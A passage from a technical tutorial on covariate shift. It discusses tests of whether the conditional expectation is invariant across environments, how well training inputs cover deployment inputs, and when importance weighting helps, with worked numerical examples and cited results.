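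Ahuja and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the label of a handwritten digit is certain, in which case their data satisfy covariate shift exactly. They add that for high values of $p$ the conditional expectation is "relatively stable" across the environments. ERM and IRM did about equally well on these data. The description "relatively stable" is fair if only the more likely label matters, because "yes" remains the better guess for a red digit as long as $p$ exceeds $1 - \psi$, which is 0.9 in the first environment. But it overstates the stability if someone will use the probability itself. At $p = 0.99$, the chance that a red digit's label is 0 falls from 8.3% in the first environment to 0.1% in the third, so a model that gives the right probability in the first would overstate it more than seventyfold in the third. Few medical labels are even 99% certain given the inputs,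 so selection by label is a more serious problem for medical data than for digits.

### Testing the condition on training data

Peters and colleagues developed their tests as part of *invariant causal prediction*, a method for finding the causes of a label. The method tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all training environments. It then returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. Deciding whether ordinary training has the right target requires only the test on the full set of inputs. The earlier example, in which $m(1)$ is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, illustrates several ways to carry out this test.

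The simplest is to add the environment label as a predictor. Train one model on $X$ and another on $X$ and the environment together, and compare their errors on cases that neither has seen. If $m(x)$ is shared, the environment adds nothing. If it is not, then with enough data and flexible models the squared error falls by

$$\sum_e \pi^e\, \mathbb{E}\big[(m^e(X^e) - m_{\text{pool}}(X^e))^2\big].$$

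In the example, this is a fall from 0.190 to 0.172. The second model must allow the effect of the inputs to differ between environments. If the label rises with the input in one environment and falls in the other, adding only a separate constant for each environment may not improve the fit.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that this test cannot detect a change in the noise alone. In their example, $Y$ is $X^2$ plus noise whose size depends on the environment, so the average label given $X$ is the same everywhere and knowing the environment does not help to predict $Y$. This is a weakness for finding causes but an advantage for checking the guarantee under squared error.

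One can also fit a model in each environment and compare the fits on inputs that occur in both. At $X = 1$ in the example, the average label is 720/900 in A and 120/300 in B, a gap of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.03. For linear models, Peters and colleagues use a test based on Chow's from 1960. They fit a regression to all environments but one, predict the labels in the one left out, and check whether the errors are larger than the noise and the uncertainty of the fit can explain. They repeat this for each environment and divide the significance level by the number of environments, so that running several tests does not produce more false alarms. With neural networks, one can train a separate network on each environment and compare their predictions on the same pictures. Strong disagreement suggests that the conditional expectation differs between environments, although networks can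 also disagree because each has too little data.

A third test uses the residuals, the differences between the labels and the predictions of a single model trained on the pooled data. Peters and colleagues compare the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the other environments combined. In the example, the pooled model predicts 0.70 at $X = 1$, so the average residual there is +0.09 in A and −0.09 in B. Heinze-Deml and colleagues extended this test to nonlinear models, and one version performed best or nearly best among their tests in a range of simulations.

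For yes/no labels it is better to compare only the means of the residuals, as Peters and colleagues suggest for logistic regression. The variance of a yes/no label depends on $m(x)$, so the residuals can vary more in one environment than in another just because the first has more cases with $m(x)$ near 1/2.

An average residual of zero can hide errors that cancel. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example in which the label follows $2X$ in one environment and $-X$ in the other. If the environments are the same size, have equal noise, and have inputs that are symmetric around zero, the pooled line has slope 0.5. The residuals are then $1.5X$ plus noise in the first environment and $-1.5X$ plus noise in the second. These have the same distribution, so the test does not detect the difference. Checking within each environment whether the residuals are correlated with the input does detect it,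 because the correlation is positive in the first and negative in the second.

The environments in these tests don't have to be sites. Peters and colleagues show that data from a single source can be split by any variable that the label does not influence, such as the year of a patient's admission. Splitting patients by the treatment they later received would be a mistake, because treatment depends on the disease. This would select patients by label, and the conditional expectation could then differ between the groups even if the original data met the condition.

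When a test rejects the condition, a single environment may be responsible, perhaps because it has a different labelling rule. Peters and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis that allows the label's distribution given the inputs to differ in up to a fixed number of environments, without specifying which ones. To test it, one checks every group of environments that leaves out no more than that number, and accepts the weaker hypothesis if any group passes.

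### How the tests go wrong

A test that finds no difference between environments is weak evidence that the conditional expectation is the same, unless the test had a good chance of detecting a difference. Suppose that $m(1)$ were 0.8 in A and 0.75, rather than 0.4, in B. With 900 and 300 cases at that input, a test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about four times in ten. The test is even less informative when the training environments closely resemble each other. Peters and colleagues point out that if the environments are identical, every subset of the inputs can pass, including those that leave out important causes. In the simulations of Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the overlap between the causes found and the true causes averaged around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a label with three causes it was at most about 0.1, partly because the tests often accepted sets with some of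 the causes missing.

With continuous inputs, hardly any two cases have exactly the same $x$, so a test has to combine cases with similar inputs and assume that $m$ changes little between them. Shah and Peters showed in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that some such assumption is unavoidable, because a test that controls its false-alarm rate for every continuous distribution has no useful power to detect a real difference.

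If the assumption is wrong, a test can also reject a condition that holds. Let $m(x) = x^2$ in two environments, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 in the first and from 1 to 3 in the second. The best straight line has a slope of 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so comparing linear fits would show a difference even though $m$ is the same. More data makes this kind of error more likely. When Heinze-Deml and colleagues raised the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000, their method became worse at finding the cause of one variable. They attribute this to small biases in the fitted models becoming statistically significant, which led the tests to reject true invariance too often. Reporting the size of the gap between environments is therefore better than relying on a significance level.

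The comparison also needs inputs that occur in more than one environment. Peters and colleagues state their nonlinear hypothesis only for values of $x$ where both conditional distributions exist. Two camera sites share almost no inputs in raw pixels, so there is almost nothing to compare. Even after a model has reduced images to features, the environments may remain far apart, as in Ahuja and colleagues' example of photographs and sketches of birds. Any comparison then depends on how the models extrapolate beyond their training data.

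Testing the training environments cannot show that the conditional expectation is the same in unseen ones. If both training sets of coloured digits had used $\psi = 0.1$, they would have had the same conditional expectation however uncertain the labels were, but it would still have been different at $\psi = 0.9$. Concluding that it stays the same at a new site requires an argument about how the labels arise and how cases enter the data.

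### When only part of the relation is stable

Even when the conditional expectation differs between environments, a weaker condition can still hold. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, study problems in which the probability of each label given the chosen inputs combines a rule that is the same in every environment with a quantity that varies but that one can estimate from the inputs alone.

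Suppose, for example, that a blood marker averages 10 in 60-year-olds with a disease and 4 in those without it at every hospital, but the share of 60-year-olds with the disease varies between hospitals. If the marker averages 5.2 among 60-year-olds at one hospital, the share there must be $(5.2 - 4)/(10 - 4) = 0.2$. If it averages 7 at a new hospital, the share there is 0.5, which we can calculate without any diagnoses from that hospital. The same formula gives the probability of disease given age from the average marker at both hospitals, even though that probability differs between them.

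This approach depends on the choice of variables as much as the full condition does. Goddard and Xiang give an example in which the split exists given a cause of the label, and also given that cause and a particular effect of the label, but generally not given the effect alone. The approach also needs unlabelled data from the deployment environment. And we must again make an assumption about a place where we have no labels, namely that the averages of 10 and 4 hold at the new hospital.

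Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, look for features that carry no information about a confounder $Z$ beyond what the label $Y$ already gives. In their small example, the first input is $Z$ plus noise and the second is $Y - Z$ plus noise, while the correlation between $Z$ and $Y$ varies between environments. If $Y$, $Z$ and both noise terms have variance 1, the best linear weights on the two inputs are 0.42 and 0.20 when the correlation is 0.8, but 0.20 and 0.40 when it is zero, so the conditional expectation given both inputs changes. $Z$ cancels when the inputs are added, and the best weight on their sum is one third in both environments.

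Bounos and colleagues obtain a stable distribution of the feature given the label, which is the reverse of what covariate shift assumes. If the distribution of the label changes, the average label given the feature can change too, as it did for the dark spot on the retina. Predicting from such a feature then requires knowing how common each label is at the new site.

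## Checking whether training inputs cover deployment inputs

Training data determine $m(x)$ only at inputs that occur in training. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients under 65 and 70% of older patients at every hospital, so the conditional expectation given age group is invariant. Suppose also that all the training records come from patients under 65. The table compares the correct predictor with one that is badly wrong about older patients.

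| Prediction under 65 | Prediction at 65 and over | Squared-error risk in training | Risk where half the patients are older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.365 |

The two predictors have the same training risk, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. They also have the same IRM penalty, because the penalty depends only on predictions for training inputs.

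### Which inputs have to occur in training

Ahuja and colleagues assume that the support of every environment is the whole input space, which guarantees that the training inputs cover the deployment inputs. Ordinary training only needs each deployment input to be in the support of at least one training environment, because ERM pools the data. If one hospital treats only patients under 65 and another only older ones, their pooled records cover both age groups. But these records couldn't be used to test invariance, because the tests compare environments where their supports overlap, and the two hospitals have no ages in common.

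Robotics engineers deliberately enlarge the combined support of their training data. Arjovsky describes a robotic hand that learned to move a cube entirely in simulation, with the simulator's settings varied at random between runs. A single simulator would have limited learning to the images it could produce. But Arjovsky thinks real camera images probably still lie outside the support of all the simulations combined.

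In Arjovsky's account, the statistician Donald Rubin encountered the coverage problem in medicine when he wanted to predict a patient's outcome $Y$ from the patient's characteristics $X$ and treatment $T$. The model made large errors when the treatments changed, particularly for patients who now received a treatment that similar patients had rarely received in the training data. Rubin called this a "missing data" problem. Arjovsky states the assumption that removes it, "strong ignorability", in two parts: every combination of patient and treatment can occur in training, and the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ and $T$ is invariant.

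The first part fails if doctors always give a drug to severe cases. The records then contain no untreated severe cases, but a hospital needs predictions for them when it uses the model to decide who should get the drug. Checking $X$ and $T$ separately would not reveal the gap, since the records include both severe cases and untreated patients.

### Inputs that are rare in training

Even under strong ignorability, Arjovsky notes, Rubin's problem matters when the data are finite and very skewed.

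Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of deployment. Of 10,000 training examples, about 100 come from the group that supplies half of the deployment cases. Let the model estimate one average label for this group and one for everyone else. The expected squared error of an average is the variance of the label, $\sigma^2$, divided by the number of examples, so the expected excess risk in deployment is

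$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \sum_g \frac{q_g}{p_g},$$

where $p_g$ and $q_g$ are the shares of group $g$ in training and deployment. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely in both groups, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the excess risk is 0.00126. The rare group accounts for 99% of it. On new data with the training mix, the excess risk would be only 0.00005, so a random validation split of the training data would hide the problem.

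Training data with the deployment mix would also have reduced the excess risk in deployment to 0.00005. Reaching that figure with the skewed mix takes about 25 times as many examples, or 250,000. Collecting 2,400 more examples from the rare group alone would require far less data and reduce the excess risk to 0.00006. Giving more weight to the group's 100 existing examples would not change their average, although weighting can matter when a model has to compromise between groups.

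### Inputs outside the support that a formula still determines

Sometimes we know enough about the form of $m(x)$ to predict where there are no data. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the deployment inputs from 2 to 3. If $m(x)$ is a straight line, the training data determine its slope and intercept, and therefore its value everywhere.

The cost is a loss of precision, which Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, quantify for a broad range of models with a correct parametric form. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the excess risk in deployment is at most

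$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

$\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the training and deployment inputs, which measure how precisely examples of each kind would determine the model's parameters. For a straight line, the trace is 2 without a shift and 50 in this example, so a model trained on the training inputs needs 25 times as many examples to match the precision of one trained on the deployment inputs. For the rare group, the trace is the sum in the previous formula, 50.5, so the number of examples needed is almost the same.

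Ge and colleagues' bound doesn't require the training and deployment supports to overlap, but the training inputs must vary enough to determine every parameter. If every training input were 0.5, infinitely many lines would fit equally well. The model's form must also be correct. If $m(x)$ were really $x^2$, the best line on the training inputs would be $x - 1/6$, and its mean squared distance from $m$ would be 0.006 in training and 17.3 in deployment.

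A weaker assumption is that the loss changes slowly as the data change. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss of ERM in deployment by

$$L \cdot d_W(P_S, P_T) + C_n.$$

Here $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and $d_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that inputs must move to turn the training distribution $P_S$ into the deployment distribution $P_T$. $C_n$ covers sampling error and the difference between the lowest attainable losses on the two distributions. This bound also holds when the distributions don't overlap, but it is useful only for small shifts. Shifting inputs from between 0 and 1 to between 2 and 3 moves them an average distance of 2, so the first term is at least $2L$. Li and colleagues give an example in which the loss grows in proportion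 to the distance, so no better general bound of this kind is possible.

### How theory measures partial coverage

Without a known formula for $m(x)$, a learner has to rely on training examples near each deployment input. Several measures describe how many such examples to expect. From here on, $P$ is the distribution of training inputs and $Q$ is the distribution of deployment inputs.

The simplest is a bound on the density ratio, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which is how much more common an input is in deployment than in training. If it never exceeds $C$, then for any predictor $f$

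$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(f(X) - m(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)(f(X) - m(X))^2] \le C\, \mathbb{E}_P[(f(X) - m(X))^2].$$

The excess risk in deployment is at most $C$ times the excess risk in training, so it shrinks at the same rate or faster as the training data grow. In the rare-group example, $C$ is 50, and the excess risk was 25 times as high in deployment as in training.

A density ratio can be unbounded, or not exist at all, even when learning is possible. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, therefore compare the probabilities of small balls. Let $B(x, r)$ be the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the diameter of the input space. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $c > 0$ satisfies

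$$P(B(x,r)) \ge c \left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma} Q(B(x,r))$$

for essentially every deployment input $x$ and every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$. A larger exponent means that training data become scarce more quickly as one looks closer to some deployment input.

| Training inputs | Deployment inputs | Density ratio | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% from a group | 50% from that group | At most 50 | 0 |
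| From −1 to 1, with density proportional to $x^2$ | Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | Unbounded near 0 | 2 |
| Spread evenly over a square | On a line through the square | Does not exist | 1 |
| On a line through a square | Spread evenly over the square | Does not exist | $\infty$ |

The last two rows show that one set of inputs can cover another without being covered by it. Training examples from the square lie close to every point of the line, but most of the square is far from any training example on the line.

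For yes/no labels, Kpotufe and Martinet derive how fast the excess error can fall, meaning the share of wrong answers beyond the unavoidable ones. Suppose that $m(x)$ has a bounded slope, that the deployment inputs fill $d$ dimensions fairly evenly, and that nothing limits how often $m(x)$ is close to one half. With $n$ training examples and no labels from deployment, the rate is then

$$n^{-1/(2 + d + \gamma)}.$$

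In two dimensions, halving the error takes 16 times as much data if $\gamma = 0$ and 64 times as much if $\gamma = 2$. A classifier that takes a vote among the nearest training examples achieves this rate. No method can improve on it in the worst case, even when given both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled deployment data cannot make up for poor coverage.

The same analysis shows when labels from the deployment site are worth collecting. In two dimensions with $\gamma = 2$, about 10,000 deployment labels are as useful as a million training examples, ignoring constants. With $\gamma = 0$, it would take about a million deployment labels to match those training examples.

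The transfer exponent depends on the worst-covered deployment input, even if inputs like it are rare. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over the deployment inputs instead:

$$\rho_h(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\left[\frac{1}{P(B(X,h))}\right].$$

A simple estimator predicts at $x$ by averaging the labels of all training examples within distance $h$. There are about $n P(B(x,h))$ of them, so noise adds roughly $\rho_h/n$ to the average squared error. If $m$ has a bounded slope, using neighbours instead of $x$ adds at most about $h^2$. When $\rho_h$ grows like $h^{-a}$ as $h$ shrinks, the best choice of $h$ gives an error of about $n^{-2/(2+a)}$.

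In the second row of the table, $\rho_h$ grows like $h^{-2}$, so the error falls like $n^{-1/2}$. If we knew only that $\gamma = 2$, we could guarantee only that $\rho_h$ grows no faster than $h^{-3}$ and that the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$. Without a shift, the rate would be $n^{-2/3}$. The averaged measure gives a better guarantee because few deployment inputs are close to 0, where the training data are sparse.

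Zamolodtchikov (2026) points out in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* that both measures become infinite when inputs have no upper limit. Zamolodtchikov replaces them with the *transfer function* $\mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}[p(X)^{-\gamma}]$, which measures how much of the deployment distribution falls where the training density $p$ is low. The function stays finite for powers $\gamma$ up to a limit $\gamma^*$, which determines how fast the error falls. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution and are twice as long on average in deployment as in training, then $\gamma^*$ is 1/2. For $m$ with a bounded slope, the error then falls at about $n^{-1/2}$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ without the shift. Zamolodtchikov's conditions exclude normal distributions, but *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) uses a related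 measure that includes them.

### Checking coverage with unlabelled data

These measures involve distributions we rarely know, so in practice we compare samples. The checks below need inputs from the deployment site but no labels.

Counting training examples by subgroup is the most direct check, and would reveal the 100 examples in the earlier case. But someone has to name the relevant groups, and combining attributes soon leaves too few examples in each group. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 groups, which average about ten examples each in a training set of 10,000. With twenty attributes, there are more than a million groups, nearly all of them empty.

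One can also train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, and $s(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ came from deployment, the density ratio is $s(x)/(1 - s(x))$. For a member of the rare group, $s(x)$ is about 0.98 and the ratio is 50.

The classifier's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 2% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training and the rest have the training distribution, the best possible accuracy is 51%, barely above guessing. Looking at what the inputs with the highest $s(x)$ have in common is therefore better. They may show a new kind of patient, or just a different image format unrelated to the label.

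The *effective sample size* summarises the density ratios of the training examples in one number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size estimates how many deployment examples would give an average as precise as the weighted average of the training examples. In the rare-group case, it is 396 for 10,000 training examples. But the formula uses only inputs that occur in training. Suppose half of the deployment inputs are of a new kind and the rest have the training distribution. Every training example then has the same density ratio, 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000. The average ratio should be 1, but here it is 0.5 because half of the deployment inputs are missing from training. Many people rescale the ratios to average 1, which removes this warning sign.

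With many features, the classifier and the effective sample size tend to raise false alarms. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each is 0.2 standard deviations higher in deployment.

| Number of features | Accuracy of the best classifier | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | About 9,600 |
| 100 | 84% | About 180 |
| 400 | 98% | A handful |

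Each feature on its own has almost the same range of values in training and deployment. If the label depends on only one feature, the training data cover that feature's deployment values nearly as well with 400 features as with one. The low effective sample size matters if $m(x)$ can depend on all the features in an arbitrary way, but then 10,000 examples would be far too few even without a shift.

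### Overlap in a learned representation

For images, comparing the features that a network extracts is often more useful than comparing raw pixels, but even good features don't guarantee overlap. In a dialogue in their paper's supplement, Ahuja and colleagues imagine one environment of bird photographs and another of bird sketches. They argue that even if the right representation is known, IRM cannot be expected to help if that representation places photographs and sketches in very different parts of the feature space. They suggest this as one reason IRM did not beat ERM in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 comparison.

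Without overlap, a flexible final step can follow one rule for photographs and another for sketches, so the IRM constraint excludes nothing. Arjovsky observes that restricting the final step makes a comparison possible again. If the final step must be linear, for example, the photographs determine its predictions for the sketches, and one can check those predictions against the sketches.

Arjovsky also considers adding a term to the training objective that pushes the features of different environments onto the same support, but warns that weighting this term too heavily can do harm. One danger is that training matches the features' distributions as well as their supports. In the earlier example, coverage is already complete because both values of $X$ occur in A and in B, though in different proportions. Only a constant function of $X$ has the same distribution in A and B, and a model that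 uses it would have to predict 0.56 for everyone.

Features can also overlap because the network has discarded a difference that matters. Removing age from the two hospitals' records, for instance, gave them the same inputs but different conditional expectations. A network trained only to separate coyotes from other local animals may give a wolf the same features as a coyote, so comparing features would not reveal that the wolf is new.

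## Choosing the model class and deciding whether to reweight

Even if every environment shares $m(x)$ and the training inputs cover the deployment inputs, ordinary training may not find the best available model for deployment when the model class doesn't contain $m(x)$. It finds the model closest to $m(x)$ on average over the training inputs, and a different mix of inputs can have a different closest model. The two remedies are a richer model class and importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by its density ratio.

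### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let the input be 0, 1 or 2, and let $m(x) = x^2$ in both training and deployment. The three inputs make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the training data, and 10%, 45% and 45% of deployment cases. Suppose the data are unlimited. The table shows the straight line with the lowest squared error for each mix, and the best quadratic. Excess risk is measured against the best of all functions of the input.

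| Model | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | Excess risk in training | Excess risk in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best line for training, $-0.21 + 1.63x$ | −0.21 | 1.42 | 3.05 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Best line for deployment, $-0.95 + 2.37x$ | −0.95 | 1.42 | 3.79 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Best quadratic for either, $x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

No line passes through all three points, and least squares puts the largest error where training inputs are rarest. The line that best fits the training distribution is 0.95 too low at $x = 2$, where 10% of the training inputs lie but 45% of the deployment inputs do. More training data would not change this. A quadratic can pass through all three points, so the same quadratic is best whatever the mix of inputs.

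If the deployment mix is unknown, $2x - 0.5$ is a sensible choice of line. It is wrong by 0.5 at every input, so its excess risk is 0.25 for any mix. Ordinary training does not produce this line because another has a lower training risk.

### Importance weighting and its cost

Under covariate shift, the expected loss at a given input is the same in training and deployment. With $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ as before, it follows that

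$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \sum_x p(x)\, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), Y) \mid X = x] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\, \ell(f(X), Y)].$$

The weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk if every deployment input can occur in training. In the example, the weights are 0.22, 1 and 4.5. Weighted training reduces the excess risk in deployment from 0.49 to 0.19, the lowest that any line can achieve.

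Reweighting increases variance. The 10% of examples with $x = 2$ then carry 45% of the total weight, so the fit depends heavily on the noise in a few labels. With 1,000 examples, the effective sample size is about 400.

Softer weights correct less of the shift but are more stable. Kimura and Hino describe two versions. The first, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, raises the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. The second divides $q(x)$ by a mixture of the two distributions, $(1-\lambda)p(x) + \lambda q(x)$, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$.

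The next table shows how the choice depends on the amount of data when the label noise has variance 100 and the density ratios are known. Each entry is the approximate expected excess risk in deployment, again relative to the best of all functions of the input.

| Model and weights | 200 examples | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, unweighted | 2.06 | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
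| Line, square roots of the density ratios | 2.08 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Line, full density ratios | 2.55 | 1.13 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic, unweighted | 2.86 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0 |

With 200 examples, the unweighted line is best because noise causes most of the error, even though the true function isn't a line and the fit is to the training distribution rather than the test distribution. With 500, the line with softened weights is best, and with 2,000, the quadratic is. The fully weighted line is never the best of the four, because the unweighted line beats it below about 530 examples and the quadratic beats it above that. The quadratic needs only one more parameter than the line, and full weighting makes more sense when a richer class would need many more.

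In practice the density ratio also has to be estimated. An alternative to the classifier described earlier is least-squares importance fitting, which looks for a function $g$ close to $w$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_P[(g(X) - w(X))^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_P[g(X)^2] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g(X)] + \text{constant}.$$

The unknown $w$ drops out of the right-hand side because $\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)g(X)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[g(X)]$, so unlabelled inputs from $P$ and $Q$ are enough to estimate it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* that errors in the estimated ratio carry over into the weighted training, and that the ratio is very hard to estimate for complex, high-dimensional data.

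### When the class contains the truth

If the model class is well-specified, weighting is unnecessary. Tian (2024) notes in *Lecture 3* that the true parameters then have the lowest expected loss at every input, so they minimise the risk in both training and deployment, as $m(x)$ did earlier.

Tian credits this analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira also showed that, with a well-specified model and a large sample, ordinary maximum likelihood is the most precise of the weighted likelihood methods. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as the loss, which is equivalent to squared error when the noise is normally distributed. If $m(x)$ in the example had been a line, full weighting would have needed about 50% more examples to match the accuracy of no weighting.

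This left two questions open: whether the result holds in samples of limited size, and whether a method that isn't a weighted likelihood could do better. Ge and colleagues answer both for a broad range of parametric models, meaning models with a fixed number of parameters. Their upper bound for unweighted maximum likelihood is the one that measured the cost of extrapolating a straight line, $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/n$ up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. They add a lower bound. For any method, some true parameter value near a given one makes the expected excess risk at least

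$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{50\,n}$$

once $n$ is large enough. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore *minimax optimal* up to constants, which means that no method can guarantee a substantially lower worst-case error. The lower bound applies even to methods that know both input distributions exactly.

Each Fisher information matrix is the average curvature of the loss at the true parameters. The matrix for training, $\mathcal{I}_S$, determines how precisely the data fix the parameters, and in large samples the estimation error has covariance of about $\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}/n$. A small parameter error $\delta$ raises the deployment risk by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top \mathcal{I}_T \delta$, where $\mathcal{I}_T$ is the matrix for deployment. Averaging this over the estimation error gives $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T \mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/(2n)$. Errors along a direction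 in parameter space therefore add a lot to the deployment risk if the training inputs provide little information about that direction and the deployment predictions depend on it.

Linear regression makes this concrete. Suppose that $Y = X^\top\beta$ plus noise with variance 1, and that the $d$ training inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In deployment their means form a vector $\alpha$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$. The curvature of the loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - x^\top\beta)^2$ is $xx^\top$, so $\mathcal{I}_S$ is the identity matrix, $\mathcal{I}_T$ is $\alpha\alpha^\top + \sigma^2 I$, and

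$$\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1}) = \|\alpha\|^2 + \sigma^2 d.$$

With $d = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, the trace is 10 if the means don't move and 110 if they move by a distance of 10. Ordinary training then needs 11 times as many examples for the same accuracy, because any error in the slope along $\alpha$ is multiplied by about 10 at a typical deployment input. The minimum sample size for the bound to apply also rises from 40 examples to about 1,000, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

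Weighting would not work here. The average squared density ratio is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, so a few examples would carry nearly all the weight in any realistic sample. Ordinary training works because, if the linear form is correct, the same linear function applies in both regions.

A shift can also increase the error when it has no effect on the label. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the deployment inputs move a distance $r$ in a direction in which the probability of "yes" doesn't change. The trace still grows from about $d$ to about $d + r^2$, because the coefficient for that direction has to be estimated from the data, even though its true value is zero.

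### When the class only comes close

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to make most problems approximately well-specified. Whether "approximately" is good enough depends on the density ratio. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study a class in which some model is within $\varepsilon$ of $m(x)$ at every input. They assume only that $m(x)$ is shared and that the density ratio never exceeds $C$. That model's excess risk is at most $\varepsilon^2$ in any deployment environment, but ERM may choose another model. For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$, they bound ERM's excess risk over $m$ in deployment, up to constants and with high probability, by

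$$C\varepsilon^2 + \frac{C \log|\mathcal{F}|}{n}.$$

The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first doesn't.

Amortila and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a class of only two models, one steady and one uneven. Suppose all deployment inputs come from a region that supplies 2% of the training inputs, so $C = 50$. The steady model is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. The uneven model is wrong by 0.35 inside the region and right outside it.

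| Model | Excess risk in training | Excess risk in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.00250 | 0.0025 |
| Uneven | 0.00245 | 0.1225 |

With unlimited data, ERM selects the uneven model, whose excess risk in deployment is 49 times that of the other model. Validating on data from the training mix would lead to the same choice.

Their alternative, *disagreement-based regression*, needs no information about deployment. It compares models two at a time, using only the set $D(f,g)$ of training examples on which the predictions of $f$ and $g$ differ by at least $\tau$. It then chooses the $f$ with the smallest value of

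$$\max_{g} \; \sum_{i \in D(f,g)} \big[(y_i - f(x_i))^2 - (y_i - g(x_i))^2\big].$$

This selects the model whose largest shortfall against any other model is smallest. With $\tau = 0.15$, the two models in the example differ by enough only inside the region, so the method ignores the uneven model's accuracy elsewhere and selects the steady model. With unlimited data, the method's excess risk is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, however large $C$ is. This guarantee requires some model to be close to $m(x)$ at every input. If we know only that some model is close on average over the training inputs, no method that returns a model from the class can avoid the factor of $C$.

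If unlabelled deployment inputs are available, weighting is an option too. Ge and colleagues show that with some misspecified models unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters, while the weighted version converges to the best ones for deployment. If the density ratio is bounded, the weighted version's excess risk over the best model in the class is at most about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_w H_w^{-1})}{n},$$

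again up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. $H_w$ is the curvature of the deployment risk at the best parameters. $G_w$ averages the squared gradients of the training losses, multiplied by $w(x)^2$, so large weights make the bound worse. In the straight-line example, this excess risk tends to zero with weighting and stays at 0.30 without it.

The theoretical case for weighting is narrower than the case against it. The lower bound for well-specified models covers every problem that meets its conditions, but the proof that weighting is minimax optimal covers only a specially constructed misspecified problem.

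### Kernel methods

Parametric theory doesn't cover models whose flexibility grows with the data. The best-studied example is *kernel ridge regression*, which chooses a function $f$ by minimising

$$\hat{R}(f) + \lambda \|f\|_{\mathcal{H}}^2.$$

Here $\hat{R}(f)$ is the average squared error on the training data. The class $\mathcal{H}$ of available functions depends on a kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. The norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal{H}}$ is larger for rougher functions, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours smooth functions.

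Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that $\mathcal{H}$ contains $m$ and that the density ratio never exceeds $B$. They show that unweighted ridge regression is then minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors for many common kernels. It doesn't need the density ratio at each input, but the right $\lambda$ depends on $B$. Up to constants and for a fixed level of noise, their bound on the excess risk over $m$ is

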